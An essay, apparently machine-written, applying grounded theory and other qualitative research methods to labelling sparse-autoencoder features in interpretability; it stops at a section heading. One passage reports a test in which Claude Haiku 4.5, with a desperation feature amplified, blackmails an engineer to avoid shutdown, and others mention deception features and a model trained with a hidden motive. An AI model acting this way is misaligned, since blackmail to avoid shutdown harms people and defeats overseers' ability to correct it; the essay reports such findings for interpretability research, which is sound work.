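# Qualitative research methods for exploratory interpretability

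## What feature annotation is, and why some researchers call it qualitative research

Feature annotation means working out what a component inside a neural network responds to. The annotator looks at text or images that activate the component and writes a short label describing what they have in common. One well-known label is "the Golden Gate Bridge". Feature annotation is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work internally.

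Some interpretability researchers call this kind of reading qualitative research, in the sense that a historian of science might use the term for the discovery of cells. Sociologists use it for a set of procedures, debated since the 1960s, for interpreting interviews, field notes and documents. Few people have tried those procedures on features, although interpreting a page of text excerpts, as an annotator does, is similar to a sociologist's work.

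### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons are poor things to label, even though they seem the natural choice, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few of the concepts matter for any one token.

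If that is right, the thing to label is a combination of neurons, or in geometric terms a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a direction of this kind, or sometimes a single well-behaved neuron, that researchers treat as one thing to interpret. The tool that finds features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few parts. For an activation vector x it computes

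x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths and sets any negative ones to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a few features account for each token. The full set of directions an SAE learns is its dictionary.

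Dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They looked most closely at one with 4,096. Eight months later, the same group at the AI company Anthropic moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves almost 12 million live features, which would take one person about a century of full-time work to read at a minute each.

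None of these features arrives with a name. The SAE produces directions and strengths, and somebody has to find out what they correspond to.

### What an annotator sees

The annotator normally works from a feature page. Neuronpedia, a public website with more than 50 million searchable features and similar vectors, shows for each one the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, its density (the share of tokens on which it is active) and a box for testing new text. One feature on the site is labelled "documentation links and related topics" and has a density of 0.006%. It promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and suppresses "documentation" itself, among other tokens. That would make sense if the feature were active just after the word "documentation" and helped the model predict the next item in a menu, but a reader could not infer this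 from the label.

Top activating examples are the easiest part of the page to read, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Bricken and colleagues found that many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples but not at weaker activations. Their features did better, though not uniformly. For example, 81% of the tokens that activate one Arabic script feature are Arabic, compared with 0.13% of the dataset. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% in its upper range. So they divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from all of them.

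*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that labels like "Golden Gate Bridge" give a false sense of security, because that description fits less than 10% of the occasions on which the feature is active. The figure is a rough estimate made by eye from a graph. Bricken and colleagues had already offered a partial reply, that strong activations matter most for the label because they change the model's predictions more than weak ones do. The effect on predictions follows from the mathematics in a one-layer model, but the case for it in a model the size of Claude rests on looser arguments.

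In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Adam Jermyn scored how well he could interpret 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. He gave each interval up to 14 points, based on his confidence in the interpretation, its fit with the examples and the promoted tokens, and its specificity. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement, but these scores came from one person, who was also a co-author of the paper.

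A feature's page can also look clear and still mislead about what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Two features both fire on the word "green" in similar passages of code, and both promote green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature feeds into features for writing colours as numerical codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when they asked for the code for green.

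They then collected ten groups of three to five features and asked a language model to predict which feature in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, the predictions scored 0.457 with top examples alone and 0.446 with promoted tokens added, so the standard page was barely better than chance for telling similar features apart. Adding the connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the features in each group because they looked alike.

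### What a label is for

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, use feature labels mostly to find things. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe the routine in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Researchers find a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did, in which something worrying happens. They look up which features were active and pick out the ones that seem relevant, such as features for distress or for the model's awareness that someone is testing it. They can then monitor other transcripts for those features, or draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on the way to an output. Without labels, researchers would have no practical way to choose features, because even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features are what the researchers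 call "boring" ones that track syntax or particular tokens.

A wrong label therefore misdirects the work that relies on it. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the engineer. Amplifying the others did not, and their connections suggested that they related to talking about desperation. A monitor built on one of those would have tracked the wrong thing. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about the deception and power-seeking features they had found, since a model can represent lies without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so.

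Much of this work is exploratory, meaning that it looks for hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) explicitly describe their work in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* as exploratory. Grouping the features of one attribution graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, so they had a language model do it for 1,000 graphs built from Wikipedia snippets. A second model rated the results for interest, and the researchers read the ten that passed this filter and found two worth presenting. In one, the text was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Its features for rivers and streams were active although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

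This suggests that the model represented a river before it named one. But the evidence comes from a single prompt, chosen from a thousand over two rounds of selection because it looked interesting. To confirm the idea, researchers would have to state in advance what planning should look like in the graph, then check prompts that had not been selected for it. Patel and colleagues cite a case where this division of labour worked. Researchers first found signs in attribution graphs that a model plans its rhymes, and separate studies then set out to characterise the planning.

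The same division applies to a single label. Templeton and colleagues treat their reading of the top examples as a proposal, then set out to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. When Bricken and colleagues had a language model write explanations, they tested it on different examples from the ones it had read. An annotator who writes a label from twenty passages and checks it against the same twenty has not tested whether it fits any others.

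### Olah and Jermyn's case for qualitative work

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Chris Olah and Jermyn argue that it is backwards, in interpretability, to treat exploratory reading as a preliminary to the real work. It can look that way to people trained in established sciences because it yields few numbers. Olah leads much of Anthropic's interpretability work, and Jermyn is the annotator who scored the 412 intervals.

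Olah and Jermyn compare interpretability to physics at two stages. A physicist today can design a gravitational-wave experiment to tell general relativity from one named rival, because the plausible theories are few and well understood, and a single measurement may be enough to decide. A physicist in the 1800s could not have learned what powers the Sun by testing the candidate explanations against each other, because nuclear reactions were not among them. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to the earlier stage, because researchers still dispute whether "feature" is even the right unit. Researchers first need to learn which hypotheses are worth testing, and a single number gives too little information for that.

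A single number also hides most of the data behind it. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look very different when plotted. Established fields use summary statistics safely because people have learned over decades what each one leaves out, but interpretability has no such experience.

Olah and Jermyn's harshest criticism in the essay concerns metrics. They see a pattern in which researchers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it with great care, error bars included. The doubtful step is the assertion, but all the care goes into the measuring. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for work that has the outward forms of science but lacks the substance. They think such numbers stay popular partly for social reasons.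 Every field accepts line plots, so a researcher who presents one is at least visibly doing science, whereas large and complicated data need purpose-built interactive displays.

Their evidence comes from their own laboratory. The standard SAE penalty grows with the strength of a feature, so it switches some features off but also shrinks the ones that stay on. Jermyn and three colleagues tried to fix this with a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, which levels off, so strongly active features incur little extra penalty. They reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the new SAEs beat the old ones, often by a wide margin, on the trade-off between two standard statistics: how many features are active at once, and how much of the model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. But when the team looked at the features,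 they found them much harder to interpret. The new SAEs had many more features that fired very often, the most frequent of them on over 10% of tokens. Neither changes to the penalty nor small changes to the architecture helped, and the team shelved the idea.

The episode gives the essay's claim some support, but it is one case, and the people who judged the features harder to interpret were also running the experiment. They noticed the problem by reading features, then found its cause with a statistic, how often the features fired. This fits the advice of Olah and Jermyn, who recommend regularly checking against qualitative results and being suspicious of new metrics, but do not propose giving up measurement. Although inspection had ruled out one design that used a tanh penalty, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) records that the penalty was back in the team's standard recipe by January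 2025. The new recipe used a different type of SAE, in which each feature has a learned threshold below which it counts as off.

When numbers cannot support a qualitative result, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure. They define this as structure in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from some other source, and so must reflect structure in the thing under study, even if nobody yet understands it. For example, the pattern of cells that Robert Hooke saw through his microscope in the seventeenth century was too regular to be noise and too intricate to be a flaw in the lens. It would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn find the same quality in the connections between curve-detecting neurons in the vision network InceptionV1. They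 describe the signal of structure as an informal counterpart to statistical significance, for patterns that no one predicted.

They also describe where it fails. Saliency maps are images meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to a network's decision. Some methods produce very detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the original picture. Whenever several things interact, such as a network and its input, the researcher has to consider whether each one could have produced the observed structure.

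The same worry applies to feature pages, perhaps more strongly. People wrote the passages on them, so the passages contain structure that doesn't come from the network. A keyword search would produce a page similar to one with twenty excerpts about the same bridge. To address this, Bricken and colleagues compared their features with those from a network with scrambled weights, and also relied on the features' effects on later output. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so if they match the label, the match has to come from the network.

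The essay leaves a second gap. The signal of structure can establish that a pattern exists, but it doesn't help an annotator decide what to call it, and annotators spend most of their time on that interpretation. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this limit for the curve detectors, where they say one could argue over the interpretation but not over the existence of a pattern. They also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

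### Two meanings of "qualitative"

The essay's tradition is clear from its reading list, which includes Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, Feynman's essay on cargo cults, a history of diagrams in physics and a talk on visual interfaces, but no work on social-science method. "Qualitative" here describes an observation that is convincing before anyone has counted anything.

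In the social sciences, qualitative research is a way of working with material that means something to the people who produced it. *How Can Qualitative Methods Be Applied to Behavior Analytic Research* gives the standard definition of methodical practices for producing knowledge about experience and action, with natural language as both the data and the form of the findings. Sociologists have trouble defining it. Aspers and Corte (2019), in *What is Qualitative in Qualitative Research*, reviewed 89 sources and found no definition that satisfied them. They settled on the distinction that the categories in qualitative research change as the work goes on, whereas a study of the wage gap between men and women starts and ends with the categories "wage", "men" and "women". Their model is Howard Becker's study of marijuana users. Becker drew on fifty interviews to work out a sequence he didn't have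 at the start, in which people learn to smoke properly, then to notice the effects, then to enjoy them.

By that test Hooke qualifies too, since "cell" was a new category. The two traditions guard against different sources of error. Olah and Jermyn worry about errors from the microscope, while *Basis for a Qualitative Research Project* describes the researcher as the instrument of social research, in both collecting and analysing data. Feature annotation needs both kinds of caution, because an SAE can produce artefacts and a reader who has seen three examples about bridges may wrongly see a bridge in the fourth.

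Machine learning has borrowed little from this second tradition, even for ordinary data labelling. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) annotated narratives using qualitative content analysis, in which analysts sort text into categories under rules they revise as they go. The researchers knew of no earlier use of the procedure as a framework for annotating machine-learning data. They suspect that it is too slow for a field that relies on benchmarks.

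Grounded theory is the best-known of the social-science methods. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced it in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), after fieldwork in hospitals on how staff, patients and families deal with the expectation of death. Qualitative research was not well regarded at the time, and Glaser and Strauss wanted to show that it could build theory as well as describe. A grounded theorist starts from data, tags pieces of it with short codes and develops the codes into categories and finally a theory. One of the two main procedures is constant comparison, in which the analyst checks each new example against those already under the same code and revises the code if the new example does not fit. The other is theoretical sampling, in which the analyst chooses what to read next to test or extend the existing categories.

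Glaser and Strauss designed this approach for studying people, and networks differ from people mostly in ways that make annotation easier. An annotator can run the network again on the same text, or on a new sentence written to settle a doubt, whereas a sociologist cannot replay an afternoon on a hospital ward. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can also record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any possible input. Silencing and stimulating have no counterpart in social qualitative research, which *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research* describes as introducing no treatments and studying people in their natural contexts. Field researchers had to rely on more comparison and reading to settle questions that an annotator can test by switching the feature off.

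Feature annotators, however, cannot correct a reading by asking the feature about it. Becker could ask a musician what he had meant, and a nurse can tell a sociologist that a category misses the point of her job. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a technique that weakens this contrast a little. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive, auditors uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

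These descriptions can be false even though they read like testimony, because training rewards them for allowing a reconstruction, and a false sentence can sometimes do that as well as a true one. One description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes, put little weight on any single statement, and look for independent evidence before relying on what they find.

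## Coding: from examples to labels and categories

An annotator often goes from a page of examples to a label in a single step. Grounded theorists take several steps, which together they call coding. Coding is slow, but it leaves a written record of the steps between the examples and the label, so a second reader can see where an interpretation might have gone wrong.

### Open coding

In open coding, the first pass through the data, the analyst codes the text line by line, or even word by word. Kelle (2005), in *“Emergence” vs. “Forcing” of Empirical Data?*, repeats Strauss's warning that beginners tend to summarise the passage instead. For example, "the customer's parcel is late" is a summary, whereas "admitting a fault" is a code because it could also apply to a passage that has nothing to do with parcels.

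Open coding turns passages into a long, untidy list of codes, which is hard to judge because no single version is correct. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) propose a way to evaluate such lists in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*. They merge the codes of several coders into one pool, then measure how much of the pool each coder covers and how far each coder's codes diverge from everyone else's. In their test, four people and four differently prompted versions of a language model coded 127 messages between the designers and users of physics software. When the researchers told one machine coder to write as many codes as it could, its coverage rose to 78.7%. When they gave it an unrelated conversation instead, its coverage fell to 35.6%, and its divergence was 75.7%, compared with 64.9% for the normal version. The measures can therefore help identify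 a coder whose codes have nothing to do with the data, but a coder can also score better simply by writing more codes.

To see how this would work for a feature, take an invented one with invented passages. Its 20 strongest examples are all apologies in customer-service email. The annotator also reads passages from lower activation ranges (the next section deals with how to choose them) and finds rejection letters and polite refusals. A few of the passages, with their line-by-line codes, might look like this:

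| Activation | Invented passage | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | "We're so sorry that your lamp arrived broken. We've run out of that model, so we can't replace it." | apologising; admitting a fault; refusing |
| Top 20 | "I apologise for the slow reply. Your refund will take another ten days." | apologising; admitting a fault; announcing a delay |
| Top 20 | "Sorry for the inconvenience, but the offer ended on Friday." | apologising; citing a rule; refusing |
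| Middle | "Thank you for applying. After careful thought, we have chosen another candidate." | thanking; stressing effort; refusing |
| Middle | "We enjoyed your story, but it isn't right for our magazine." | praising; refusing |
| Low | "That's so kind of you, but I can't make it on Saturday." | thanking; refusing |

The obvious first label is "apologies". It fits all 20 top examples, so an annotator who read only those would have no reason to doubt it.

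### Constant comparison

The annotator now compares the passages from the lower activation ranges with the apologies, and will revise the label if they do not fit. The label "apologies" does not fit the letter to the job applicant, because nobody in it apologises. The annotator could dismiss one such case as noise, since weak activations are often messy, but the magazine's letter and the declined invitation contain no apology either.

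Comparison also leads the annotator to reread passages that seemed settled. All 20 apologies turn out to come with bad news: the shop can't replace the lamp, the refund is late, the offer is over. Because apologies and bad news always occur together in the top examples, the annotator could not have told from those examples alone which one mattered. The annotator changes the label to "polite delivery of bad news".

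Every passage in the table also contains a courteous set phrase (an apology, thanks or a compliment), and the feature might respond to those phrases whether or not bad news follows. The annotator therefore records "courteous set phrases" as a second candidate label and does not yet choose between the two. A thank-you note for a birthday present would help to decide, because only the second label predicts that the feature will be active there.

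Comparing the rejection letter with a job offer that opens in the same words can help distinguish between the labels only after the two texts diverge. Most language models process text from left to right, so the feature's activity must be identical on the shared opening. If the feature is already active on "Thank you for applying", even the revised label needs work, because the letter hasn't delivered any news yet. A label such as "news is likely to follow" might be better.

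### Axial and selective coding

Open coding and comparison produce categories. In axial coding, the analyst takes one category at a time and asks how the others relate to it. Strauss and his co-author Juliet Corbin provide a fixed scheme for this, the coding paradigm, whose headings are the phenomenon people are dealing with, the conditions that cause it, its context, intervening conditions, the strategies people use to handle it, and the consequences of those strategies. In Kelle's example of chronic pain, a researcher first identifies typical situations patients face and typical ways of managing pain, then examines which strategies go with which conditions. Axial coding produces a set of statements that link categories.

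For the invented feature, the scheme is easy to fill in. Someone has to disappoint a reader. The cause is a complaint, an application or an invitation; the strategy is to apologise or give thanks; and the consequence is that the reader learns the answer without taking too much offence. This analysis is plausible, but it describes people who write letters rather than the network.

An annotator would need different headings, such as the words and earlier features that switch the feature on, those that keep it off, and the tokens and later features that it promotes. If the invented feature promoted "unfortunately", "however" and "unable", that would support reading it as bad news rather than courteous phrases. It would also suggest that the feature helps the model prepare a refusal before writing it.

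Strauss and Corbin finish with selective coding, in which the analyst picks one core category and relates all the others to it. Glaser's counterpart is theoretical coding, which connects codes through abstract terms such as cause, context and degree. Both turn related categories into a short theory. An annotator would need several features to do this. The theory might be, for example, that a complaint feature activates the bad-news feature, which then activates a feature that promotes "unfortunately". Most annotators don't need this step, because a label can help somebody find a feature without being part of a theory.

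### Three schools

Grounded theorists disagree about where categories come from, and Kelle traces the disagreement to two conflicting ideas in the founding book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. Glaser and Strauss advised researchers to ignore the literature on their subject at first, so that categories could emerge from the data uncontaminated. But they also wrote that nobody approaches reality as a blank slate, and that a researcher needs "theoretical sensitivity", the ability to see data in theoretical terms. They did not explain how a researcher could set the literature aside and still use this sensitivity.

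Glaser continued to hold that categories should emerge from the data. In his approach, the researcher starts without a precise question, codes whatever turns up, and later draws on a long list of theoretical terms, which Glaser sorted into "coding families". Kelle calls the list a hotchpotch. For example, it includes "cause" and "consequence", but knowing those words doesn't tell a researcher which events are the causes. The list is of little use to beginners, and experienced theorists can manage without it.

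Strauss and Corbin created the coding paradigm to give beginners something they could use. They also allowed researchers to read the literature before starting. In a polemical 1992 book, Glaser accused them of forcing categories on the data. According to *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology*, he regarded their version as a different method and named it "full conceptual description". Kelle thinks Glaser was partly right but exaggerated. The paradigm comes from one tradition in social theory, which focuses on what people intend and do, but using it requires few assumptions about action beyond those most people make in everyday life. Kelle advises researchers who study large social systems to build their own paradigm, and that seems like good advice for annotators too.

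Kathy Charmaz thinks that analysts help to make the categories they report, as the title of her book *Constructing Grounded Theory* (2006) suggests, so they should examine their own part in the process. She and a co-author called silent authorship a "false but reassuring" myth (quoted in Thomas and James, *Reinventing grounded theory*, 2006).

The three schools would treat the bad-news feature differently. A follower of Glaser would start without a list of expected labels. A follower of Strauss and Corbin would work through the headings and so would check the promoted tokens. A follower of Charmaz would ask why the annotator noticed manners first, when a lawyer might have coded the same emails as "admitting liability". The fixed headings look most useful for routine annotation, provided they describe a network, because they make it harder to forget half the evidence. Charmaz's question matters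 most when somebody chooses the final wording.

### How circuit researchers group features

Researchers who draw attribution graphs do something like axial coding without calling it that. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) take their features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the output of certain parts of the network. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so they label the features and then merge related ones into "supernodes".

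The researchers label features mostly by hand. They sometimes start from automated labels, but they found human labels more reliable. Features in early layers tend to be easy to label because they respond to particular words, as do features in late layers because they promote particular words. Features in middle layers are more abstract, and the researchers interpret them using passages, promoted tokens and connections to other features.

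In one case, researchers gave a small model the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They treated the three features as a single unit because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, and all three fed into the same later features.

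This is close to axial coding, with headings suited to a network. The researchers group features by what activates them and what they affect, much as Strauss and Corbin relate a category to its conditions and consequences. The researchers can also calculate the strength of each connection and test the result. Suppressing either the "Digital" features or the "Analytics" features affected the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

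Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) built the same routine into *circuit-tracer*, a free software library. A user clicks on a feature, reads its strongest examples and writes a label. The user then pins the important features, groups those that seem to have similar functions and intervenes on them to check the interpretation. The web address of the finished circuit stores the labels and groups.

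The grouping step, as both papers present it, lacks several safeguards that a grounded theorist would expect: a written definition of each group, a search for features that ought to belong but don't fit, and a second person who groups the same features independently. Ameisen and colleagues also choose the basis for a group according to the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They do this because the relevant property changes from prompt to prompt, and none of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. But forming categories with a conclusion in view is what Glaser called forcing.

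Ameisen and colleagues also treat misfits more loosely than constant comparison would allow. They keep a feature in a supernode if one of its meanings is relevant to the prompt. On a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". This is defensible when the aim is to explain a single output, but the group's label then describes what the feature contributes to that prompt, and a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the feature in general.

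Interventions make up for some of this. They can show that a group has no influence or the wrong influence, but they are much less able to show that it is badly named. Suppressing the Michael Jordan group makes "basketball" less likely, and the effect would be the same if the researchers had called the group "famous athletes".

Ameisen and colleagues report a result that didn't fit the expected pattern in another experiment, in which they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. When they suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as expected if it had added the final 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warned readers not to make too much of the first match. Grounded theorists deliberately look for cases that don't fit.

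### Criticisms of grounded theory

The oldest criticism is that nobody can observe anything without some theory. Glaser's language of emergence resembles Francis Bacon's advice, four centuries ago, to clear the mind of preconceptions before looking at nature. Few philosophers now think this is possible. Kelle describes junior researchers who tried to approach their interviews without preconceptions. They had no way to decide what was relevant, so every word seemed important, and they ended up with more codes and notes than they could handle.

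Grounded theorists can reply that theoretical sensitivity was in the method from the start. Reichertz, in *Abduction*, argues that Strauss and Corbin's version already involves reasoning from surprising facts to new explanations, not just generalising from cases. This defends their version, but not Glaser's claim that theory comes straight from the data. Annotators are in the same position as Kelle's junior researchers. An annotator who has read about Golden Gate Bridge features will more easily recognise another landmark feature, while one who had never read about features would hardly know where to begin.

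If theory always influences coding, the analyst may see only what the theory predicts. Suddaby (2006) warns in *What Grounded Theory Is Not* that researchers who use grounded theory to test a preconceived idea will probably find the categories they expected and overlook others. Anyone who searches a feature dictionary for deception features runs the same risk.

Kelle's answer draws on Karl Popper's idea of empirical content, which is roughly how much a statement rules out. An annotator can safely start with a vague heading such as "what switches the feature on", because it rules out almost nothing and so can guide the work without deciding the answer. A specific heading such as "deception" rules out a great deal, so the annotator should treat it as a hypothesis that could be wrong.

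Suddaby's main complaint is that people use the term "grounded theory" to excuse loose work. He has seen authors say they used grounded theory when they had used correlations, word counts or pure introspection. When he pressed some of them for details, he found they had forced ready-made categories onto data they had perhaps collected at random. He now checks whether a paper shows constant comparison and theoretical sampling, and whether he can follow how the categories came from the data.

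He is just as critical of researchers who follow every step mechanically, moving from open codes to theoretical ones without interpreting anything, and he complains of a "neurotic overemphasis on coding". Corbin and Strauss had already conceded in *Grounded Theory Research* (1990) that an analysis can be technically grounded and still be unimaginative.

In *Telling a story or reporting the facts?*, Sheard (2022) analysed 32 peer-review documents on four of her own health research papers. The reviewers wanted line-by-line coding of all the data, which they thought would make the results replicable. Sheard argues that such demands push researchers towards surface description, and she cites earlier warnings that cutting text into small units can strip away its context. She was judging her own reviewers, so the sample is not neutral, but the worry about context applies to features too, because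 a feature page already cuts documents into short excerpts before anyone starts to code.

Thomas and James want to abandon the method altogether. They object to three words in the title of the founding book:

- **Theory.** They say that grounded theorists offer interpretations of the kind people make every day and then claim the explanatory power of natural science. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's phrase "inference ticket" for what is missing. When doctors noticed that patients with ulcers often carried a certain bacterium, they could not yet infer that it caused the ulcers. An ulcer might have made it easier for the bacterium to move in, and it took a great deal of further research to settle the direction of cause.
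- **Ground.** There is no neutral footing from which to interpret, because interpreters cannot set aside their own lives and beliefs.
- **Discovery.** People discover the moons of Jupiter, which were there already, but they invent telephones. Thomas and James think that categories are more like telephones.

Charmaz's emphasis on construction answers part of this, but Thomas and James ask why anyone should still call the result grounded theory. Fiona James, in *Where are the Grounds for Grounded Theory?*, argues that even Charmaz's version relies on fixed meanings in its analytic practices. Nelson, who used the method for a doctorate in education, accepts in *Navigating grounded theory* that it is hard to defend against such criticisms in some cases, above all in its purist forms. The criticisms weaken the claims people make for the practical procedures more than the procedures themselves,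 since none of the three objections shows that comparing a new passage with old ones is a mistake.

### Abductive analysis

Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, keep the procedures of grounded theory but replace its inductive logic with abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles S. Peirce. They argue that induction cannot produce new ideas because it only generalises about categories the researcher already has. In abduction, a researcher observes something surprising and thinks of an explanation that would make it unsurprising, which is a reason to suspect that the explanation is true.

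The invented feature shows the difference. From twenty apologies in a row, the annotator can generalise by induction that the feature responds to apologies, and more apologies would only make the annotator more confident. The rejection letter is surprising on that view, but it would be expected if the feature responded to bad news, so the annotator has a reason to suspect bad news. This does not prove that the feature responds to bad news, because courteous phrases would explain the letter equally well.

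Timmermans and Tavory tell researchers to start with as much theory as possible, without committing to a favourite, because only people with expectations can be surprised. Their main example is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but when she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations in depth, she found that all three complied with NASA's rules. She therefore replaced the misconduct explanation with a theory of how an organisation can gradually come to accept greater risks as normal. She then tested this theory on the conference call held the night before the launch, and the same factors explained the decision.

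Timmermans and Tavory recommend three habits that make surprises more likely:

- **Revisiting** means returning to the same data later, with something new in mind. Timmermans had studied resuscitation in two emergency departments and could not explain why staff tried so much harder with some patients than with others. Coding had turned up many differences but no organising principle. He found one when he went back to his notes while reading an older book on how hospitals treat the dying. Staff made greater efforts for patients whose lives they judged more worth saving.
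- **Defamiliarisation** means making ordinary material look strange, for instance by writing down every word that people say. An annotator could hide the highlighted token and try to guess where the feature is active.
- **Alternative casing** means forcing oneself to read one excerpt as an example of several different things. The rejection letter could be an example of refusing, of formal style, of the opening of a letter, or of text that is likely to contain "unfortunately" soon.

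After that, the researcher looks for cases that break the new explanation, since Timmermans and Tavory see little value in collecting more that fit.

The abductive version of the method is the most useful for feature annotation. It gives the annotator a reason to read beyond the top examples and keep rival labels, without assuming that labels emerge by themselves. But the evidence for it is thin. Timmermans and Tavory support it with two success stories, one of them Timmermans's own, without comparing abductive researchers with anyone else. They also acknowledge that Peirce never gave a good account of how to choose among endless possible hypotheses. He sometimes appealed to an instinct for truth, which they replace with training and wide reading.

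### Human words for a network's features

Some of these criticisms are weaker when the subject is a neural network. Thomas and James complain that grounded theorists cannot justify causal claims, but an annotator can switch a feature off and see what changes. Their point about discovery also applies only in part. The network and the SAE determine which texts activate a feature, whether or not anyone reads those texts. The comparison with Jupiter's moons isn't exact, because training a different SAE might have produced different features, but the annotator still finds the pattern and invents only the phrase "polite delivery of bad news" to describe it.

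The criticisms about theory and forcing are more serious when researchers study a network instead of people. Thomas and James argue that people can interpret each other because they share a human life. They imagine a researcher who reads that a child approached a teacher with a book, and that the teacher shouted "No!" and pushed the child outside. Any reader would form some opinion about whether the teacher acted reasonably. That reaction is useful in research on people, because the teacher and the child have such reactions too. It also tells an annotator a good deal about the person who wrote a passage. But the annotator is trying to find out what a network computes, and there is little reason to assume that the network sorts text as people do. A feature label is also a claim about objective reality, and Suddaby says that grounded theory suits such claims less well than questions about how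 people interpret reality.

Forcing a category onto the data is therefore harder to notice in interpretability than in sociology. A sociologist who imposes the wrong category usually picks one that somebody in the field might use. An annotator has only human categories to choose from, and the best description of a feature may not be among them. The bad-news feature might respond to a mixture of position in a letter, formality and the likelihood of a negative word, and English has no name for that mixture. The label "polite delivery of bad news" would fit most of the passages, and the rest would look like noise.

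For their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of each feature over all pairs of two-digit numbers. Within that range, the plot fully describes what the feature responds to, and the label is just a convenient name. Some features responded to combinations that few people would think of as a concept, such as one number that ends in 6 and another that ends in 9. Nobody can draw up a similar grid of all possible letters, so for most features the annotator has to rely on words.

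Careful wording can limit what a label implies. "Text in which someone politely gives bad news," "tact" and "empathy" would all fit the same 20 emails. The first label describes the passages, and further passages can show it to be wrong. "Tact" suggests that the network has a social skill, and "empathy" suggests that it has feelings about the customer.

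## Which examples to read and when to stop

An annotator can code twenty passages carefully and still write a bad label if the passages were poorly chosen. A feature active on 0.006% of tokens has 60,000 activations in a corpus of a billion tokens, far more than anyone will read. Somebody has to choose a few of them, and the annotator has to decide when reading more is no longer worth the time.

### Choosing passages

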